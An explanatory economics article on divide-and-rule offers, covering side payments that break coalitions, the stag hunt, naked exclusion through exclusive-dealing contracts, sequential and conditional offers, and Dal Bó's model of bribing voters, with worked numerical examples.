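# Divide-and-rule offers: how paying a few members can break a coalition

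## What is a divide-and-rule offer?

A divide-and-rule offer is a benefit that a strong party gives to some members of a group so that the group can no longer stop it. The group could win if its members held together, but once enough of them accept, the resistance fails and the rest bear the loss. Economists know the tactic mainly from "naked exclusion", in which a monopolist pays some customers not to buy from a rival. Political scientists know it mainly from Barry Weingast's model of citizens facing a ruler. The name comes from a much older maxim, *divide et impera*.

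In a small example, three farmers, Ada, Ben and Cal, draw water from a river that a company wants to divert. They can stop the company in court, but only if all three join the case. Joining costs each of them 1. If the company diverts the river, each farmer loses water worth 10, and the company earns 8 from each farmer's share, or 24 in all.

Now the company offers Ada 10 to stay out of court. She would lose 1 overall by fighting alongside Ben and Cal, but the 10 would fully make up for losing her water, so she takes it. Ben and Cal cannot win without her, so they drop the case and lose 10 each.

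| | Ada | Ben | Cal | Company | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three farmers fight | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Nobody fights, no money changes hands | −10 | −10 | −10 | +24 | −6 |
| The company pays Ada 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | +14 | −6 |

The company is the *payer*, the dominant party that makes the offers. The farmers are the *members*, and Ada's 10 is a *side payment*, a benefit the payer gives to a particular member for leaving or not joining the resistance. Each member's loss if the resistance fails (written x*) is 10, and the payer's gain from each member (π) is 8. The *threshold* (N*) is how many of the N members the payer must win over for the resistance to fail. Here N is 3 and N* is 1. If any two farmers could bring the case, N* would be 2.

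An offer to Ada alone is a *targeted offer*, which economists call "discriminatory". A *uniform offer* of 10 to all three farmers would cost the company 30, more than the 24 it stands to earn. In this example, the company profits only because it can pay one farmer and not the others.

A member is *pivotal* if their choice decides whether the resistance succeeds. Ada is pivotal as long as Ben and Cal are ready to fight. Once she has left, Ben is not pivotal, because he loses his water whatever he does. If the company wanted his signature too, it could then buy it for a token sum, even if it would have been expensive before Ada left.

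In a large group, any one person seems unlikely to be pivotal. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) formalizes this intuition in a general model where one principal makes offers to many agents. Each agent has a small chance of failing to respond, say because the reply gets lost in the mail. That chance may shrink as the group grows, as long as the expected number of lost replies still rises without limit. Then no agent can count on giving the deciding reply, and in the limit the agents behave as if their own choices made no difference to the total.

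An *externality* is a loss or gain that one member's choice causes for the others. Ada's departure moves Ben and Cal from −1 to −10, a loss of 9 for each of them that she does not count when deciding. Externalities can also be positive. In one of Segal's applications, a corporate raider offers to buy shares from many shareholders. Each shareholder who sells helps the others if the raider would run the firm better, but harms those who keep their shares if the raider would loot it. Paying people one at a time is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when acceptance hurts the people who did not accept.

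### The stag hunt

Ada, Ben and Cal might have failed even without a bribe. If Ada expects Ben to stay at home, going to court only adds a cost of 1 to a loss she will suffer anyway. Game theorists call this kind of situation a *stag hunt*. Everyone does best if they all cooperate, but cooperating alone is worse than not cooperating.

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters who want a deer must all stay at their posts, but a hare runs past one of them and he goes after it. In the longer quotation in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Rousseau adds that the man who caught his hare would care very little about making his companions lose their prey. Economists now call a loss like theirs an externality.

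The philosopher Brian Skyrms put numbers on the story in *The Stag Hunt* (2001). In the two-person version, a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The outcomes where both hunt stag and where both hunt hare are *equilibria*, meaning that no one gains by changing only their own choice. Both hunters prefer the stag outcome, but hunting hare is safe. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so chooses hare. A hunter expects more from stag only if they are more than 75 percent confident that the other will hunt it too.

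This problem is worse in larger groups. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow while a thousand cannot. Skyrms explains that when everybody's help is necessary, each person has to trust all the others. If the payoffs stay the same and each hunter decides independently, each of three hunters must think each of the others about 87 percent reliable. With a thousand hunters, the figure is above 99.97 percent.

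Some joint tasks lack this weakness. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, compares two rowing boats. In one, the men sit side by side with a single oar each, and a man who rows alone goes in circles. In the other, they sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, and either can row the boat home alone. An outsider could keep the first boat from reaching shore by paying one man not to row, but the same payment would only slow the second boat.

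The farmers' game is a stag hunt in which fighting costs 1 and can save 10, so Ada should fight if she sees more than a 10 percent chance that both of the others will. If the company offers her a side payment of *s* for staying out, that chance must be more than (1 + *s*)/10. An offer of 4 raises the threshold to 50 percent, and an offer of 9 raises it to 100 percent. Above 9, Ada does better by staying out even if she is certain that Ben and Cal will fight, so "all three fight" is no longer an equilibrium. A smaller offer is enough to keep her out if she already doubts that the others will fight.

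In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperation in a single round collapses with no outside help. Repetition changes this. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and the victim 1. After every round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Two players who cooperate until betrayed can expect 7.5 each over the whole game. Someone who always defects against such a partner can expect 7, and the partner 4, while two constant defectors can expect 5 each. Each player now does best by matching the other's strategy, as in the stag hunt.

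But anyone could get one of the cooperators to become a constant defector by paying them only slightly more than 0.5, and the other player would then lose 3.5.

### Paying, threatening, silencing and sowing doubt

People use "divide and conquer" for many things besides payment. The Volokh Conspiracy's blog post *Divide and conquer!* gives examples from a few weeks of news, ranging from carmakers and their dealerships to interior designers and small rooms. The post presented an academic paper on the phrase, *Divide and Conquer*, in which the law professors Eric Posner, Kathryn Spier and Adrian Vermeule (2010) argue that the maxim stands for "a complex of ideas related by a family resemblance", whose mechanisms and implications differ. They sort these mechanisms with the two games just described, the stag hunt and the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their applications include labour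 law, the separation of powers, imperialism, litigation and antitrust.

The divider in their account is often a third party who is not a player in the game but will suffer if the players cooperate. In the farmers' case, that third party is the company. In the working-paper version, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) say such a party can pay bribes, impose penalties, or sabotage the channels through which the players communicate. Any of the three can break up the same lawsuit, but each affects a different part of it.

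A penalty changes Ada's payoffs, as a bribe does. Suppose the company can credibly threaten to make her 10 worse off if she sues. Fighting successfully would then leave her at −11 and staying out at −10, so she stays out, as she did when bribed. But she ends up much worse off than with the bribe, and the company keeps the whole 24. A payer with a believable threat therefore has little reason to spend money on a bribe, though a payer without one can still bribe her if it has the funds.

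Cutting communication doesn't change the payoffs, but it makes it harder for Ada to learn what Ben and Cal intend. This would matter only if it pushed her confidence below 10 percent in the farmers' case, or below 75 percent in Skyrms's hunt. Cutting communication therefore does the most damage where cooperation was already risky.

Sowing distrust also works on beliefs, by giving members a reason to expect the worst of each other. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models a related doubt, about the aggressor. An attacker has two possible victims, and the second does not know whether she is next. No one pays anybody. Victims lose something if they are conquered, and they also lose something by fighting. Fighting together is better for them than surrendering, but fighting alone is worse.

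Suppose the loss is 10, fighting adds a loss of 3, and the attacker wins 80 percent of the time against one defender but 20 percent against two. A defender then expects to lose 11 by fighting alone and 5 by fighting alongside another. The bystander should join only if she thinks she is more than 50 percent likely to be next.

The chance that the bystander is also worth attacking depends on what the first attack reveals. Suppose the attacker's possible values for the two targets are spread evenly, with 1 as the highest value and the first target always worth at least as much as the second. The chance that the second is also worth attacking is then (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the cost of an attack. At a cost of 0.2, the chance is two thirds, and the bystander joins the defence. At 0.5, it is one third, and she can reasonably stay out, after which the first victim surrenders. Che and colleagues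 conclude that more costly aggression can be easier to carry out piecemeal, because an attack that breaks a strong norm looks like a special case.

The two victims stay divided only if they don't know that the attacker wants both of them. When everyone knows this, they resist together. The company's offer to Ada can work even if she knows exactly what the company plans, is certain that Ben and Cal will fight, and talks to them for as long as she likes, because 10 is still more than the 9 she gives up by leaving. Better information may be enough to unite a group whose only problem is doubt, but it does not by itself stop a payment of this size from working.

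Dividing people may not always help the divider. Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, described a model by Brenton Kenkel of a conqueror who demands tribute from several groups. Kenkel disputed that the conqueror necessarily benefits when these groups fight each other, despite the familiar intuition that this keeps them from fighting the conqueror. This report is about payment, although in practice a payer may combine it with threats, rumours or silence, and members who are in doubt are cheaper to buy.

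### Why members accept, and why the price can be low

Models of such offers address two puzzles. One is why members accept an offer that leaves them jointly worse off. If the three farmers decided as one body, the company could not buy them off. Giving up the river without a fight would cost them 27 in total (30 in water, less the 3 they save in court costs), and the company can pay at most 24 without making a loss. Ben and Cal would even have reason to pay Ada to stay. The offer works because the company deals with Ada separately and the farmers have no binding agreement covering the harm her departure does to Ben and Cal.

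In Segal's model, the problem comes from what a member gets by refusing. The payer has to make acceptance at least as good as refusal, so if other members' acceptances make refusal worse, the payer can offer less. The payer therefore profits from deals that make holdouts worse off, even when those deals destroy value overall. Including every member in the contracting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Segal cites a range of earlier models in which all the agents take part and the outcome is still wasteful.

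The other puzzle is why the total paid can be far below the total harm. Part of the answer is that the company compensated one farmer and ignored two, so it paid 10 to cause 30 of damage. The money can also come from the people who lose. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) studies leaders who take from some people and share part of the takings with others to buy their support. A similar gap in lobbying is called the Tullock paradox, where people who want political favours can often get them for much less than the favours are worth.

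Compensating only a few members doesn't fully define a divide-and-rule offer, because sometimes every member accepts and ends up worse off. Suppose the rules change so that any two farmers can bring the case, which raises N* to 2, and the company offers each farmer 1 to stay out. If Ada expects Ben and Cal to accept, she cannot sue alone, so she gets −10 by refusing and −9 by accepting. She accepts, and Ben and Cal reason the same way. Universal acceptance is therefore an equilibrium, in which the company pays 3 to do 30 of harm. In another equilibrium, Ada accepts the money while Ben and Cal expect each other to fight. Each of them is then pivotal, so both refuse, and the river stays where it is.

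A payer who cannot count on the farmers to expect the worst must spend more. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, analyses offers that members can accept without guessing what the others will do. The payer ranks the members and makes the first an offer worth accepting whatever the others do. Each later offer is worth accepting given that everyone ranked earlier has accepted. Ada is offered slightly more than 9 because she might be pivotal, and Ben is offered slightly more than 9 because he might be pivotal once Ada has accepted. After that, Cal can no longer change the outcome, so his offer can be close to zero. The total is a little over 18, six times the price at which all three would have accepted out of pessimism, and the company still makes a profit.

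## How can a seller shut out a rival by paying only some customers?

In an exclusive-dealing contract, one party promises to trade only with the other. Usually a retailer promises to buy from a single supplier. The promise often has an innocent purpose. For example, a supplier that pays for advertising does not want shops to use it to attract customers and then sell them a competitor's goods. Economists call exclusion "naked" when the seller wants the promise only to keep a rival out and no one offers another justification.

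In this case, the seller is the payer and its customers are the members. Customers resist by staying free to buy from the rival, because if enough of them do, the rival will enter the market and bring the price down.

### The Chicago argument

By the middle of the twentieth century, American courts routinely held exclusive-dealing contracts illegal. In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi, early members of the Chicago School of antitrust, objected that a seller could not profit by using these contracts to exclude a rival. Customers would want compensation for the lower prices they gave up, and this would cost the seller more than the monopoly would earn. Richard Posner and Robert Bork extended the argument in the 1970s.

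In *Exclusive Dealing*, Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2014) give the example of a retailer who buys 30 units at $10 each, which is also what each unit costs to supply. If the retailer promises to buy from only one supplier, that supplier will raise the price to $25, and the retailer will buy only 15 units. The retailer then pays an extra $15 on each of those units, which gives the supplier $225. The retailer also loses $112.50 on the 15 units it no longer buys, because they were worth more to it than the $10 each they used to cost.

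The retailer will not sign for less than its loss (x*) of $337.50, but the supplier will not pay more than its gain (π) of $225.

Economists call the missing $112.50 a *deadweight loss*, a loss to one party that nobody else gains. It arises whenever a monopolist charges a single price above cost and customers buy less as a result. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, as it does here, x* is always one and a half times π.

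Bork concluded that courts should treat exclusive dealing as legal in every case. He wrote in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that no case had ever shown it to injure competition, although later in the book he endorsed a ruling against one such arrangement. After the book appeared, courts routinely approved exclusive dealing contracts unless someone could explain how a particular one hurt consumers.

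The arithmetic depends on fierce competition after the rival enters. *Exclusive Contracts with Cournot Competition* (Johansen and Shaffer, 2020) shows that under other forms of competition, exclusion can be profitable even when customers' choices don't affect each other. The retailer's numbers can illustrate why. Suppose two suppliers with the same costs each decide how much to sell, as in the standard Cournot model, and the price settles at $20 instead of $10. The retailer then buys 20 units and gets a surplus of $200, while each supplier earns $100.

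If one supplier shuts out the other, its profit rises from $100 to $225, a gain of $125. The retailer's surplus falls from $200 to $112.50, a loss of $87.50. A signing bonus of $100 would therefore leave both the supplier and the retailer better off, while the rival would lose $100 in profit.

The Chicago argument also depends on each customer being able to secure the low price alone, which is possible if a rival will enter to serve even one customer. A customer who signs then loses x* whatever the others do, and does not harm the others by signing. The seller has to pay every customer the full x*, and it loses money on each one.

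### A rival that needs 15 customers

Many businesses, such as factories and newspapers, have to reach a certain size, called the *minimum efficient scale*, before their costs are low enough to compete. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) based their reply to the Chicago School, *Naked Exclusion*, on this fact. Suppose a market has 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to reach that scale. If a seller signs exclusive contracts with 86, only 14 are left, so the rival stays away and all 100 customers pay the monopoly price.

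If a customer expects nearly everyone else to sign, she expects the rival to stay out, so she gains nothing by refusing. She may as well sign, even for a very small payment. If all the customers reason this way, the seller gets its monopoly almost for free.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen's example shows how the price of a retailer's signature can fall from $337.50 to $1. They place the retailer among 90 identical ones and give each supplier fixed costs of $400 a year, with a margin of $2 a unit on the first 200 units it sells. Suppose one supplier offers every retailer $1 to sign, and all but one accept. The holdout wants only 30 units, which would bring another supplier a margin of $60 and leave it with a loss of $340. The other suppliers therefore close down, and the holdout has to buy from the first supplier at $25 a unit without a bonus. Its surplus is $112.50, compared with $113.50 if it had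 signed.

But if the same retailer expects nobody else to sign, the $1 is a bad deal. The other suppliers will stay in business, so the retailer can refuse and keep buying at $10. Rasmusen and colleagues found two equilibria in their model, one in which the customers sign and the rival stays out, and another in which nobody signs and the rival enters.

The rest of the model is deliberately simple, so that nothing else could explain the exclusion. The contract is only a promise not to buy from the rival and makes no commitment about future prices. The rival has the same costs as the seller, and the market has room for at least two firms of efficient size, so the seller is not a natural monopoly. The formal version assumes free customers, those who haven't signed, split evenly between the two firms once the rival enters. A rival that needs 15 customers would then need 30 free ones, and the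 seller would have to sign up only 71.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen later acknowledged that the 1991 paper contained errors. It described a bonus open to any customer who signed, which is a uniform offer, but in one of its proofs the seller paid x* to only N* customers, which is a targeted offer. According to that proof, if the seller could afford to pay N* customers the full x* each, every customer would expect exclusion to succeed and would sign for nothing.

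That last step doesn't follow when all the customers answer at the same time. Once the seller has offered them nothing, it can't raise its bid later, so they can all refuse and let the rival in. The seller's ability to pay more would deter them from refusing only if it could make further offers, as it can when it makes them sequentially.

### Segal and Whinston's model

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) distinguished uniform offers from targeted ones in *Naked Exclusion: Comment*. Chen and Zápal (2022) restate Segal and Whinston's model in *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers*, then extend it to customers of different sizes.

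First, the seller makes its offers, and the customers accept or refuse at the same time. The rival then sees how many have signed and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to enter. Finally, the firms set their prices. The seller charges the monopoly price to everyone who has signed. If the rival has entered, it wins all the customers who have not signed by charging them no more than the seller's cost per unit, which it can afford because its costs are lower. If the rival has stayed out, those customers pay the monopoly price too.

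The rival enters only if its profit from the free customers would exceed the cost of entry, and this determines N*. Take a market with 10 customers, where π is 10 and x* is 14. Suppose each free customer would bring the rival a profit of 5 and entry costs 18. Four free customers would bring in 20, which is enough, but three would bring in only 15. The seller therefore has to sign up seven of the ten, and N* is 7. The rival is harder to keep out when entry costs less. If entry cost 12, three free customers would be enough for the rival, and N* would be 8.

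A customer who signs loses 14 even if the rival enters, because she has promised not to buy from it. Unlike a farmer who takes the company's money while the other two sue, she cannot take the payment and still benefit from the others' resistance. She therefore needs 14 in compensation unless she expects to lose the 14 anyway.

### The same offer to everyone

Suppose N* is 7 and the seller offers each of the ten customers 1 to sign. A customer who expects the other nine to sign loses 14 if she refuses and 13 if she accepts, so she accepts. If she expects nobody else to sign, she loses nothing by refusing and 13 by accepting, so she refuses. Both "everyone signs" and "no one signs" are equilibria, as they are for any uniform offer between 0 and 14. If everyone signs, the seller pays 10 and gains 100.

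*Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier's experimental study of these contracts, compares this situation to a stag hunt in which the seller sets the payoffs. Signing is the safe choice. Refusing helps a customer only if at least three others also refuse, because the rival needs four customers who haven't signed.

A customer offered *t* does better by refusing if she thinks the chance of this is greater than *t*/14. For an offer of 1, the threshold is about 7 percent. The seller cannot profitably offer everyone more than 10, and even an offer of 10 is worth refusing if she thinks the chance is above about 71 percent. A small uniform offer therefore works only on customers who are very pessimistic.

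Rasmusen and colleagues gave several reasons why customers might be pessimistic when the seller is an established monopolist. Each customer may expect the others to stay with the familiar supplier. The seller also gains nothing from a contract that fails to exclude the rival, so customers may take the offer as a sign that it will succeed. Finally, the seller can often choose when and how to make the offer, and may leave customers little time to talk to each other.

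The same paper conceded that exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily. They all prefer the outcome in which no one signs, and they can keep an agreement to refuse without a court to enforce it. If the other nine customers keep to the agreement, the tenth would lose by signing for less than 14. Segal and Whinston make this precise by ruling out any outcome that a group of customers could improve on by changing their answers together, provided that none of them would then want to go back on the new plan. When customers can coordinate in this way, they turn down every uniform offer below 14.

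To be sure of success, the seller would have to offer everyone slightly more than 14, so that signing was worthwhile whatever the others did. All ten would then accept, and the seller would pay 140 to gain 100. Seven signatures would have been enough, but the seller has to pay all ten because a uniform offer is open to everyone. In general, the seller pays Nx* to gain Nπ, and always loses money because x* is greater than π. The Chicago conclusion therefore still holds for uniform offers, as long as identical customers can coordinate.

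Customers of different sizes can weaken this protection. Chen and Zápal show that the same flat payment can then be enough for the small customers but far too little for the large ones. Suppose seven customers are like those above, three are each three times as large, and the rival cannot survive on the large ones alone. A payment just above 14 wins over all seven small customers. Each large customer would need 42 to make up for its loss, but accepts the 14 because the rival is already shut out. The seller pays about 140 and gains 160, which is 10 from each small customer and 30 from each large one.

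### Paying seven customers out of ten

Suppose the seller again faces ten identical customers but can now target its offers. It offers slightly more than 14 to each of seven customers and nothing to the other three. Each of the seven is better off signing, whatever the others do, so all seven sign. The rival stays out, and the other three pay the monopoly price without compensation. The seller spends about 98 and gains 100.

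Talking does not help the customers this time, because no group of them can do better by changing its answers. If the seven agreed to refuse, each would get at most the competitive price, and the seller is paying each of them slightly more than that price is worth. The other three would like to stop the deal, but the rival needs four free customers, so their refusals cannot bring it in.

If N* is 8, the same tactic costs 112 and the seller gives up. Exclusion succeeds against customers who coordinate whenever

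N*π* > N\**x**,

which means that the profit from all the customers exceeds the full compensation of the ones the seller needs. The seller loses 4 on every customer it pays and gains 10 on every customer it doesn't. With seven paid and three unpaid, it loses 28 and gains 30. With eight paid and two unpaid, it loses 32 and gains only 20.

| Offer to ten customers (π = 10, x* = 14) | Seller pays | Seller gains | Profit |
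|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to everyone, and all sign out of pessimism | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Just over 14 to everyone | 140 | 100 | −40 |
| Just over 14 to seven customers (N* = 7) | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| Just over 14 to eight customers (N* = 8) | 112 | 100 | −12 |

*Module 8*, Georgiadis's lecture notes from Northwestern University, gives a smaller example with three customers, a π of 9 and an x* of 12. The rival needs two free customers, so the seller has to sign up two of the three. It pays them 24 and earns 27. Georgiadis calls the result for uniform offers fragile because it relies on customers failing to reach an outcome they all prefer. He considers exclusion much more robust once the seller can treat customers differently.

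A seller can cause large losses for a small profit. When N* is 7, the ten customers lose 140 and get 98 back, a net loss of 42. The rival would have earned 50 from ten free customers after paying 18 to enter, so it loses 32. The seller gains only 2. Exclusion causes a net loss of 72 overall, but the seller goes ahead because it doesn't have to compensate the three unpaid customers or the rival.

Like Ben and Cal, the three unpaid customers would have reason to bid against the payer. Together they stand to lose 42, and a small extra payment could persuade one of the seven to stay free, which would be enough to bring in the rival. But in Segal and Whinston's model, customers can coordinate their answers but cannot pay each other.

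Dividing both sides of the condition by Nx\* gives N\*/N < π/x\*, so the seller can afford to buy the customers it needs only if their share of all customers is smaller than the ratio of its gain to a customer's loss. That ratio is about 71 percent in the example. With straight-line demand it is two thirds, as for the retailer who loses $337.50 while the supplier gains $225.

By this measure, the seller in the 1991 paper's best-known example could profitably sign up 86 of the 100 customers at full price only if a customer's loss were no more than about 16 percent greater than the seller's gain. With straight-line demand the loss is 50 percent greater, so the seller would lose money. It could exclude the rival only if the customers were pessimistic or it could approach them one after another. Targeted offers to customers who answer together and can coordinate would work only if the rival needed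 at least 35 of the 100 customers, rather than 15. The market would still have room for two firms in that case.

In all these examples, only one firm can ask for exclusivity. In *Naked Exclusion under Exclusive-offer Competition*, Kitamura, Matsushima and colleagues (2025) study two established suppliers that can both make exclusive offers. A supplier that fails to exclude the other may be excluded itself, so it has more to lose than a monopolist facing a newcomer and is willing to offer more.

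### The limited conditions for exclusion

In their reply, *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked Segal and Whinston for improving their analysis. They also agreed with Bork that a seller normally cannot profit from excluding a rival in this way, because the contracts cost too much. Exclusion can still be profitable and harmful under what they called "certain limited conditions". These are that firms in the industry need some minimum scale to survive, and that customers expect the tactic to succeed and cannot coordinate against it. No single customer can then stop the exclusion, so none has any bargaining power, and in the extreme case the seller pays nothing.

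Segal and Whinston's results imply that a seller does not always need customers to fail to coordinate. It does if it makes uniform offers to identical customers, or if it wants their signatures for almost no payment. But if it can target its offers and N*π* exceeds N\**x**, customers will sign even if they understand the whole scheme and talk freely, though the seller has to compensate N\* of them in full.

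*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1999), a longer draft of the reply, added that a seller's size does not determine whether it can exclude a rival. A firm with 70 percent of the market cannot use that share to keep out a rival that needs only 10 percent, because it would have to tie up more than 90 percent of the customers. The draft also considered a rival that has already invested heavily and will not leave soon. Customers could buy from that rival for as long as it lasted, so they would want compensation for giving it up. The seller would then have to pay for exclusion, though it could still be profitable.

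Both versions warned lawyers and judges against using the theory to ban exclusive dealing outright, partly because it did not fit the leading Supreme Court cases. In 2014, Ramseyer and Rasmusen still favoured a strong presumption that exclusive dealing is legal, but they advised courts to be sceptical of exclusive contracts that offer different terms to different customers.

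## How can the price of breaking a coalition fall to zero?

The seller who needed seven customers out of ten had to pay them about 98, because all ten answered at once and could coordinate. It could have got the signatures for nothing by making *sequential offers*, approaching the customers one after another so that each saw what earlier ones chose before answering. A payer can also get close to zero when everyone answers at once, by making *conditional offers*, whose size depends on what the other members do. In both cases members give in because of money the payer would spend if they resisted, and since they don't resist, the payer doesn't have to spend it.

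### One customer at a time

Segal and Whinston analyzed the case where the seller approaches customers one at a time, and each gives a final answer before the next hears an offer. With the same ten customers, π is 10 and x* is 14. As before, a customer who signs loses 14 even if the rival enters, and the seller still earns 10 from her.

If N* is 7, the rival enters only after four refusals. Suppose the first three customers refuse. The seller now needs all seven remaining customers to accept, and each can demand 14 because her refusal would let the rival in. The seller would spend 98 to gain 100, so it would pay them.

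The third customer can foresee that if she refuses after the first two have refused, the seller will buy the remaining seven customers' signatures and she will pay the monopoly price anyway. Refusing gains her nothing, so she signs without payment, or for a token sum if she needs some reason to sign. The first two customers can reason the same way. Each signature also reduces the number the seller still needs, which makes later refusals even less useful. All ten sign, and the seller gains 100 without spending the 98.

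If N* is 9, the seller has to pay, but it can still keep the rival out. Two refusals would now bring the rival in. If the first customer refuses, the seller needs all nine others to accept, which would cost 126, so it gives up. The first customer can therefore hold out for 14.

The next six customers can do the same. If six have signed and the seventh refuses, the last three signatures would cost the seller 42. It already earns 60 from the customers it has, so shutting out the rival would add only 40, and it would stop there. But if seven have signed and the eighth refuses, the seller would buy the last two signatures, because they would cost 28 and shutting out the rival would add 30. Since refusing gains her nothing, the eighth customer signs for free, as does the ninth. The seller has paid seven customers 14 each, 98 in all, to gain 100.

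Segal and Whinston's general rule repeats this reasoning backwards from the end:

S₀ = N\*

Sₖ₊₁ = (Sₖx\* − Nπ) / (x\* − π), rounded up to a whole number

Here k is the number of further refusals that would let the rival in, and Sₖ is the number of signatures the seller must already hold at that point to succeed in keeping the rival out. The chain starts at N*, the number of signatures that is enough to exclude the rival whatever anyone else does.

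To derive the formula, suppose the seller holds s signatures and k + 1 more refusals would let the rival in. Until the seller holds Sₖ signatures, a single refusal would make it give up, so each customer can demand x\*. After that, the rest sign for nothing, so the seller still has to pay (Sₖ − s)x\* in total. Success is worth Nπ before these payments, while giving up leaves the seller with sπ from the customers it has already signed. The seller therefore carries on if Nπ − (Sₖ − s)x\* ≥ sπ, and solving for s gives the formula.

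At the start the seller has no signatures, and N − N\* + 1 refusals would stop it. Exclusion therefore occurs if S at N − N\* + 1 is zero or less. It costs the seller x\* times S at N − N\*, or nothing if that value of S is negative. For example, when N is 10, N\* is 9 and x\* is 14, S₀ is 9, S₁ is 7 (6.5 rounded up) and S₂ is 0 (−0.5 rounded up), so the seller succeeds and pays 14 × 7 = 98.

| Signatures needed, out of ten | Full price of those signatures, if customers answer together | Price if the seller asks one at a time |
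|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140, so the seller gives up | The seller gives up |
| 9 | 126, so the seller gives up | 98 |
| 8 | 112, so the seller gives up | 0 |
| 7 | 98 | 0 |

A seller that could profitably buy all the signatures it needs at full price can get them for nothing by asking one customer at a time. Sometimes this works even when the full price is too high. For example, eight signatures would cost 112, more than the seller gains. But if the first customer refused, the seller could still bring in the others by paying a few of them, so she gains nothing by refusing.

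### Why many small members are weaker than a few large ones

Suppose a payer gains 1 from each of 100 members, each member loses 100, and the payer needs 80 of them to sign. Together the members would lose 10,000, and the payer would gain 100. Once 79 members had signed, the last signature would cost 100 and add only 21 to the payer's gain. The payer would not buy it, and so has no reason to buy the earlier ones. In the formula, S stays at 80 no matter how many refusals the payer can absorb, and the attempt fails.

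If there are 1,000 such members and the payer needs 800, it can tolerate 200 refusals. With 798 signed up, the last two would cost 200 and add 202, so the payer would buy them if it had to, and S₁ is 798. Each further refusal that the payer can tolerate lowers S again, by two at first and by ten at the end. S falls below zero after 182 steps, fewer than the 200 refusals the payer can tolerate, so everyone signs without being paid.

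The scheme that failed against the original 100 members can succeed at no cost against 1,000, even if the payer's total gain is no larger. If each original member is split into ten smaller ones, each smaller member loses 10 and brings the payer 0.1. The members' joint loss is still 10,000, the payer's gain is still 100, and the payer still needs four fifths of the group.

In the group of 100, buying off the last holdout costs more than the payer still has to gain. In the group of 1,000, no member is large enough for this to happen. In general, a payer can begin only if x\* is at most (N − N\* + 1)π, the value of the last signature it needs. The formula also implies that, for any ratio of x\* to π and any required share smaller than the whole group, a large enough group will sign without payment.

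A coalition's size is therefore a poor guide to its strength. A thousand smallholders would be harder to buy off than a hundred large farms if the payer had to compensate each of them. But when the payer asks them in turn, each smallholder correctly sees that the payer could do without her.

### Members who can coordinate but still give way

In the seller's market, the customers are safe until enough of them have signed, and then the price rises for all of them. Other groups weaken gradually, because each member who signs leaves those still free worse off. Genicot and Ray (2006) study a payer facing such a group in *Contracts and externalities*. They assume that the members never fail to coordinate, so no member gives in merely because they expect the others to.

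If the payer can approach each member only once, the model has a single equilibrium, with two phases. The payer first makes simultaneous offers to a number of members, on good though varying terms. It then approaches the rest one at a time, and the terms drop abruptly to nearly the worst that a free member could ever face. For example, if each of ten villagers gets 1 for every villager still free, including herself, they start with 10 each, but the last one still free would have 1. The villagers whom the payer approaches late would get offers close to 1.

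A payer who can come back to the same member faces more resistance. The model then has many equilibria, and in some of them the members hold the payer off for a time, but they must give way in finite time. In the working-paper version, Genicot and Ray (2003) found that the longest possible delay grows without limit as people become more patient, valuing later payoffs almost as much as present ones. Even so, the members' average payoff, with later payoffs discounted, stays below what they would have had if the payer had never come, and the gap doesn't close as patience grows.

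So members who coordinate perfectly can delay the outcome, and some of them can get good terms, but they cannot keep what they had. This result is stronger than the one for targeted offers, which fully compensated the seven customers who signed.

### Promises that depend on how others vote

Lobbyists, too, may bargain with legislators one after another, and *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) includes a lobbyist seeking to pass a bill as an application of its sequential bargaining model. When a group decides by vote, an outsider can use another method, which works even if everyone decides at the same time. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how an outsider can steer a committee's decision without paying anything.

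In a draft of the paper, Dal Bó (2004) gives the example of three neighbours who own a green space together. A developer wants to buy it very cheaply and fill it with houses. She needs two of their three votes, and each neighbour loses 10 if the sale goes through. Left to themselves, they will probably vote it down.

The developer could pay two of them slightly more than 10 each for a yes vote. If she can pay only for yes votes as such, no cheaper offer makes her certain of winning. But she can instead promise each neighbour 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be pivotal, which happens when exactly one of the other two also votes yes. For any other yes vote she promises 0.1. Each neighbour then faces these payoffs:

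| How the other two vote | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0.1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 1 (11 from the developer, less the loss of 10) |
| Both yes | −10 | −9.9 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so a neighbour doesn't have to guess how the others will vote or know what the developer has offered them. All three vote yes, so no single vote decides the outcome, and the developer never has to pay the promised 11. She pays 0.3 in total, and the neighbours lose 30 between them. The scheme would work even if the houses earned her only 1.

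The three neighbours cannot solve this problem just by agreeing to vote no. Any of them gains 0.1 by breaking the agreement, and if one has broken it, either of the others gains 1 by doing the same. The developer has turned the vote into a prisoner's dilemma, and Dal Bó points out that the neighbours would need enforceable contracts or repeated dealings to escape it.

The same design works on a committee of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity. Under unanimity, every yes vote is pivotal, so the developer would owe all three neighbours the full 11. The seller who needed all ten customers failed for a similar reason. Either method lets a payer avoid paying only if the payer can do without at least one member.

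The developer must also be able to reward decisive votes differently from other votes. If she sees only the result, she can promise two neighbours a payment for a favourable decision, but the price then returns to slightly over 20.

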